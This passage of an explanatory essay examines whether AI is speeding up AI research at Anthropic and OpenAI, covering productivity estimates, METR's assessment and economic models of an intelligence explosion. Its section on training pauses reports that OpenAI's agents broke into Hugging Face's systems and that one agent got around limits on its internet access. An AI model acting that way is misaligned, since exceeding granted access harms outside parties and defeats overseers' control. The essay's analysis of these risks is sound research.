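One reason is that slow steps limit the whole process, as they do in chip design. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose that 80% of the work becomes ten times faster and the rest stays the same. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so the whole is only 100/28 ≈ 3.6 times faster. The result is very sensitive to the share:

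| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole, if that share becomes 10 times faster | Whole, if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Writing 80% of the code is also not the same as doing 80% of the work. If researchers spent 30% of their time on code, the first row of the table would apply. Anthropic has already seen this effect. Claude produced code faster than people could review it, so review became a bottleneck.

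Thomas Kwa of METR thinks that the eightfold figure nevertheless implies a large gain. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, standard economic models all make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become cheap. In one common model, output is proportional to

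code^*a* × other work^(1−*a*),

where *a* is the share of time that goes into coding. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^*a*, which is 2 if coding takes a third of the time and 1.5 if it takes a fifth. The weak point is the assumption about quality, because engineers have less reason to leave out code of little value when it costs them almost no effort. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

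### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

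This is good evidence that the models have improved, but it does not mean that training can become 52 times cheaper. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Google's engineers had presumably left much less room in the code that trains Gemini, where AlphaEvolve cut total training time by 1%.

In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and few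 research problems have a score that agents can check so easily. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results are therefore useful for comparing models, but the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

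An independent test gave a less favourable result. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may be hard to please on their own subject. The result still fits the companies' reports that the models are strong at carrying out experiments and weaker at deciding which ones matter.

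OpenAI's data on its coding agents show a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the agents' output by stage of research, using a scheme from Epoch AI. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

### How much of the work the models do

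In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how far AI has automated the company's research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

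Anthropic built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. The models might overrate AI's contribution, or staff might document their use of AI more thoroughly as it becomes normal. These problems make the 26% figure doubtful, but one of them would have to change greatly within six months to produce the whole rise from under 1%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also commits to giving outside evaluators access to its data.

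OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The intern needs much supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The company found that success rates had generally risen since January. But the writer Ramez Naam thought OpenAI's chart of its models' results on real research tasks looked flat.

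Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. According to Tunguz, an investor, the median researcher's daily inference use rose from $14 in late March to more than $600 by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. It doubled about every four weeks, close to the monthly doubling that Epoch AI reported in October. The heaviest tenth of users each consume more than $7,000 worth a day, or more than $1.75 million over 250 working days.

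With more chips, a laboratory can now run more research agents as well as larger training runs and more experiments. The extra computing power also makes the agents' contribution harder to measure. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the computing power available for experiments had also grown a lot.

### How much faster the researchers think they are

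In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with little confidence, a gain of about 1.55-fold for staff overall and 1.75-fold for research engineering. By Amdahl's law, making 40% of the work ten times faster would produce a gain of about 1.55-fold.

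People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI on each of their tasks. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but there is no obvious reason to think people's estimates have become more accurate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises the same problem with surveys that Anthropic relied on earlier in the year.

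By October the average estimate among Anthropic employees who used its best internal model was about 12-fold, double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded the answers, which came from informal polls on Slack, as very weak evidence. Code per engineer rose from eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter to 45 times in the third, a much faster increase than in the employees' estimates.

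Anthropic's official estimates were more cautious. In its August Risk Report, the company stated that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the true speedup might exceed two times.

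### METR's estimate

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They accepted no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

METR's assessment rests largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

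The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. When models from all developers were included, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

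The result also depends on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7-fold with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding the internal models raised it to 1.9-fold. Epoch AI's figure for the public frontier, 14 points a year since September 2024, shows no doubling either.

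METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This agrees well with Anthropic's estimates from August and September, but METR used much of the same internal data, so it is not independent confirmation.

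The evidence that Anthropic's research accelerated is much stronger than the evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Even with training compute ruled out, experimental compute, staff and data remain possible causes, and Anthropic's quarterly computing bill rose about elevenfold between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. METR also thinks that something other than AI contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason is plausible, but without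 the redacted evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where models improve fastest, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as the models take over more of the research. METR found no convincing sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back within twelve months, though its view on this changed several times during the assessment.

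Even if the twofold estimate is exactly right, it does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's computing power and staff were growing throughout, and its researchers mostly used Claude as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

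The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report and now works at METR, believes Anthropic has crossed it.

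### What the laboratories' leaders expect

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay on 12 September that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was now driving progress, and he asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call. A few days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary).

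A paper published the same month by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, discusses how such a process could become an intelligence explosion. According to Exame, it cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Progress would not have to accelerate further for this to happen. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or five more doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. But METR's current tasks are too short to test whether the trend continues beyond 16 hours, and a well-specified software task is easier than a research project of the same length.

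Before METR's assessment, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's figures count against that view, at least for Anthropic, though he would still be right if the true figure is at the lower end of METR's range.

### Training pauses

Both companies stopped some training in 2026 for safety reasons, although they had the technology and money to continue. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause has ended, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned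 run on 28 August. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

The pauses affected particular models more than research as a whole. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because of its possible cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as many GPUs, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

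In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause of training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would resume only with additional safeguards, and by early October it had not announced a restart.

Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a company that stops alone mainly changes who is in the lead. No such agreement exists. The last of Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training in September or October, around the time Amodei called for a slowdown.

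## Three calculations of whether AI progress can feed itself

Anthropic's record cannot show whether AI progress could speed up without additional chips and staff. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 try to calculate what would happen if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing while AI systems did more and more of the research. All three build on the Jones model, in which ideas can get harder to find as a field advances. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what the AI systems doing the research would run short of.

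### Can more researchers replace experiments?

AI research requires thinking, which people or AI systems can do, and computing power to test ideas. Better software could let a laboratory run more AI systems as researchers on the same chips, but they would have to share the same computing power for experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing per employee. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Taxis and drivers are complements, since a firm with one taxi and a hundred drivers gains little from another driver.

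The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows but experimental compute does not, if the two count equally at the start.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a laboratory whose AI can do everything a human researcher can:

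d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *F*^*λ*

This is the research equation of Whitfill and colleagues, except that research effort, *F*, combines experimental compute with labour. The labour includes AI researchers, and their number grows with algorithmic efficiency, *A*. With a fixed number of chips, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, the return to research, *λ*/*β*, has to exceed 1.
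- If σ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. With a share of one third, the return would have to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, *β* has to be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find. Human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the computing power each laboratory used per employee with the ratio of its wages to the price of computing. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The comparison gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and computing look like good substitutes.

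They then repeated the estimate with a different measure of experiments. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, experiments should be measured by the number of such tests a laboratory can run rather than by the FLOP it uses. The cost of each test more than triples every year if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and computation per dollar about 1.5-fold. Laboratories kept paying for these tests despite the rising cost, which suggests that they had no good replacement. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

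Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experimental compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for that year implies a very different ratio, since it puts only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would. The assumption is especially damaging for the frontier version, because it fixes the number of frontier-size experiments that every laboratory could run, and the regression is meant to measure the effect of that number.

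The result for raw computing also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a reason to expect that experiments will not hold back progress. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of both. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version implies that this does not help, because better algorithms improve the frontier model as much as they improve the experiments. The laboratory can still run only the same number of tests at frontier size.

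The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. Developers predict the loss of large runs from small ones, which supports Forethought's view. But the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with the size of the run, so small tests can greatly understate the value of a good idea. AI systems might also become better than people at learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays constant, but if it kept improving, the limit would be less strict.

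### What one ECI point would have to add

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, avoid choosing a formula for how labour and computing combine. They ask how much research effort rises when the models get better, whatever the reason. In their model, AI progress speeds up by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

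Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another. The responses form a loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The condition depends on the product of the three elasticities. If it is less than 1, the gain from each round is too small to offset the growing difficulty of research.

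The paper uses a return to research of 1, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. It takes capability to rise by 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold gain in efficiency. Nobody has a good estimate of the response of research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

One more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. (Percentages here are differences in natural logarithms, which are slightly lower than ordinary percentages.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

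Claude Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive by March 2026, as they said, each point raised their productivity by (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%. That is below 15%, so the condition fails. The true gain per point is probably smaller, because the fourfold figure is very likely too high and people's work is only one part of research effort.

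In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". The calculations in the table test it using published estimates and are not results from the paper. Loop strength is the product of the three numbers, and progress would speed up by itself if it were above 1.

| Efficiency growth per year | ECI points per e-fold | Effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength, fourfold speed-up | Loop strength, twofold speed-up |
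|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 6.5 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 3-fold | 4 | 25% | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 12% | 0.73 | 0.36 |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%. A fourfold speed-up gives 9% per point, which would be enough. A twofold speed-up gives only 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every row. What Anthropic and METR estimated for Anthropic's research as a whole is closer to twofold than fourfold.

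The only combination that passes does not fit the history of the index. At 6.5 points per e-fold, tenfold efficiency growth would add 15 ECI points a year and fivefold growth in training compute another 10.5, but the frontier has gained only 14 to 16 points a year in total. At 4 points per e-fold, compute growth accounts for about 6.4 of those points, which leaves 8 to 10 for better algorithms. Each ECI point would then have to increase research effort by 11% to 14%, so even a fourfold speed-up falls a little short.

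However, these figures are averages over more than a year, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones. Reaching 15% per point would require research effort to double every 4.5 points, or about every four months at the frontier's recent pace. Anthropic's staff did double their informal estimates within a few months, but those estimates are weak evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how to estimate the missing number from spending. Figures they cite imply that one ECI point is worth 15–30% more copies of the same model. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the response of research effort. For the response to reach 15%, the share would have to be between half and all of research spending. No laboratory has published this share. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute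 going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the spending share may be rising fast from a low level.

### Two ceilings on automated research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. At a given time, AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. Two ceilings then limit research output.

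**The tasks left to people.** With unlimited AI labour, people could all move to the tasks that AI cannot do, but those tasks would still hold up the rest. Output could rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people would achieve without AI. Here σ measures how easily more work on one research task makes up for less on another. If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and automating 90% of the tasks makes research at most 10 times as fast. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370 times. *Capability*, in this model, is the share α.

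**The supply of AI labour.** A fixed number of chips can run only so many AI researchers. When a model learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover all of them. The supply grows only if each task takes less computation. Tadepalli calls this *efficiency*, and also counts doing a task better with the same amount of computation. The term refers here to running models, whereas in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues it refers to training them.

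Research speeds up indefinitely only if both ceilings rise fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The return for each ceiling is the number of times that ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and both returns have to exceed 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into growth of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or 2.5-fold. Research effort, measured by staff at the leading laboratories, grows 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold. The return is therefore

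0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have grown 1.93 a year since 2023, or almost sevenfold. Software accounts for an estimated 46% of that growth, and the rest came from computing power, which the model holds fixed. The next step is to convert longer horizons into automated tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that is still left to people. This corresponds to an exponent of 1.31, so the return is

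(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/(0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5,

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. The 0.39 is 1 − σ.

The exponent is poorly measured, because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5. Leading models already have horizons of about that length, so the calculation relies on guesses about longer tasks. But even the lowest exponent that Tadepalli considers, 0.52, would give a return of about 1.4 if the other inputs stayed the same, well above the level at which progress can feed itself. A slightly lower estimate for efficiency, however, would bring the return below that level.

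### Why 49% is not a forecast

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published estimates. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return.

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so AI progress explodes | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and half the weight in the efficiency estimate is on prices for a small set of open-weight models over about a year and a half. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

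The calculation also leaves out two possible limits. It counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so they never wait for an experiment to run or the next model to train. If either wait holds up progress, some of the 49% would not explode.

Counting experimental compute as part of research effort changes the central result. Tadepalli puts the growth of effort in that case at 1.15 a year, so the efficiency return would be 0.92/1.15 = 0.80, and the condition would fail.

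Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it might be. People always keep some tasks in the model, so it cannot describe fully automated research. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task.

The finding that efficiency is the tighter condition held in 80% of draws, so it is more reliable than the percentage. But it too assumes that experiments and training are not the real limit.

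### Where the papers contradict each other

| | Whitfill and Wu | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Does all research work | Adds to research effort, by an amount to be measured | Does a growing share of tasks |
| Possible shortage | Experimental compute | Any input that weakens the effect of better models | Inference compute, human work |
| Condition | σ above 1 and return to research above 1 | Product of three numbers above 1 | Two returns above 1 |
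| Result | Possible with σ of 2.58, implausible with −0.10 | About 0.56, so not yet | 1.07 and 3.45, so barely |

Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is too weak for AI progress to feed itself, while Tadepalli's central estimate is that it is just strong enough. Both results can be right, because the loop could be too weak today and become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much recent improvements in models have added to research in which people still make most of the important decisions. Tadepalli calculates how the loop would behave after AI has taken over nearly all tasks.

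The two papers also start from almost the same return to research, 1 and 1.07. With a return this close to 1, any additional loss in the loop stops the acceleration. Tadepalli assumes that AI labour grows in step with efficiency, but Cunningham and colleagues include a loss between a better model and more research, which by their figures is almost half.

The papers contradict each other about experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier version is right, a fixed amount of experimental compute prevents an explosion no matter how fast Tadepalli's two returns grow, unless ideas get easier to find. In Tadepalli's model, limited experimental compute cannot prevent an explosion. Tadepalli uses Whitfill and Wu's estimates only as indirect evidence for σ, because those estimates concern a different kind of computing power.

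They also treat the dependence of algorithms on scale differently. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains appeared only in larger runs. Tadepalli includes the part that does not depend on scale, 0.09 a year, as one of four estimates and gives it a weight of one sixth. If that figure alone described progress on fixed computing power, the efficiency return would be 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues set the problem aside in their calibration, but an appendix gives an extreme example:

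*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here better algorithms *A* improve capability *C* only until *A* reaches the level of training compute *T*. After that, even perfect automation of research would not raise *C* until the laboratory had more chips.

### The measurement that would decide most

Tadepalli calculates that knowing exactly how fast inference efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth.

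That measurement would be valuable, but it could not settle the dispute about experiments. It would be more decisive to measure how much faster algorithms improve when a laboratory adds AI researchers but no experimental compute. If progress hardly changed, Whitfill and Wu's frontier version would be close to the truth, and the growth of inference efficiency would matter much less. If progress rose nearly in proportion to the number of researchers, the response of research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues lack, would be much easier to estimate.

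Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways laboratories could find out. They could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, but this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. This survey would be a poor substitute for the experiment, because people have estimated their own gains from AI badly.

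### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which help the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could start improving faster while broad ones keep improving at their old pace, for example because a model can practise endlessly on problems that software can check but has little data on running a hospital. The likely result is very uneven progress, with AI solving long-standing mathematical problems while messier work changes slowly.

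Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Part of the acceleration in the evidence from Anthropic could also be narrow, because the index behind METR's twofold estimate mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The acceleration may not stay narrow, though, since a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with every kind of task.

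An acceleration can also stop soon after it starts, because Amdahl's law applies inside a training run as well. If two procedures each take half of the computation and AI can improve only one of them, the run can never become more than twice as efficient. Progress might speed up sharply for a while and then stall until AI can improve the other one.

Cunningham and colleagues point to a METR test that fits this pattern. AI agents tried to make a small language model called NanoGPT train faster. Human contributors' work on this task costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but they found few more after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence about where the limit lies.

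*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives a similar threshold and shows how a loop can fall back below it. Burtsev divides the gain that returns through the loop by the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements build on each other when this ratio is above 1. In one example, research gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. With an assumed gain of 3, the ratio starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when *x* reaches one third, which ends the self-amplifying phase unless a new method moves the limit.

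Burtsev's model also includes the time it takes to turn an improvement into a new system. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, an additional gain grows at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, no matter how much research the laboratory does during the cycle. A feedback loop that has just crossed the threshold may therefore look like ordinary progress for some time.

In Tadepalli's model, any progress that keeps accelerating in this way reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for instance, *A* grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Whatever the equation, reaching infinity in finite time requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink towards zero. If a new model always takes three months, a year contains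 four generations at most. Such a delay is an argument against a mathematical singularity, but progress could still accelerate extremely fast and reach a dangerous pace.

Laboratories can also cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose that each of two laboratories keeps 0.7 of a gain through its own loop and gets 0.4 through improvements at the other. By Burtsev's formula, the combined ratio is 1.1. Calculations for Anthropic alone, like the one with 16 ECI points, could therefore leave out a loop that runs through the whole industry.

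### When computing power keeps growing

The three calculations hold computing power fixed to isolate the effect of software, but computing power is still growing. In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the loop amplifies itself, because it speeds up the gains and the rise in difficulty equally.

The result changes if revenue from the models pays for chips. More capable models bring in more revenue, which developers spend on chips for the training and experiments that produce even more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that adds this economic loop to the software loop, but they do not calculate its size.

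Numbers in their paper allow a rough calculation. Each year, AI companies' revenue grows about threefold and the frontier gains 14 ECI points, so revenue rises by about 8% per point. At 6.5 ECI points per e-fold of training compute, buying chips for training adds 0.08 × 6.5 ≈ 0.5 to the loop strength. Spending on experiments and AI researchers adds about 0.3 if computing makes up two thirds of research costs. Added to the 0.56 for the software loop with a fourfold speed-up, the total is 1.4, well above the threshold. At 4 points per e-fold, the total is 0.9, and if the speed-up is also only twofold, it is 0.7.

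This arithmetic probably overstates the strength of the economic loop, because it attributes all revenue growth to better models, when some of it comes from customers discovering what existing models can do. It also leaves out data. But it shows that AI progress could accelerate even if software alone cannot sustain it.

Such an acceleration would be slower than one through software, because chips and data centres take time to build. Local opposition can also stop projects. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The industry as a whole cannot grow faster than the supply of chips, though a single company can by outbidding other companies or renting from them, as Anthropic has done.
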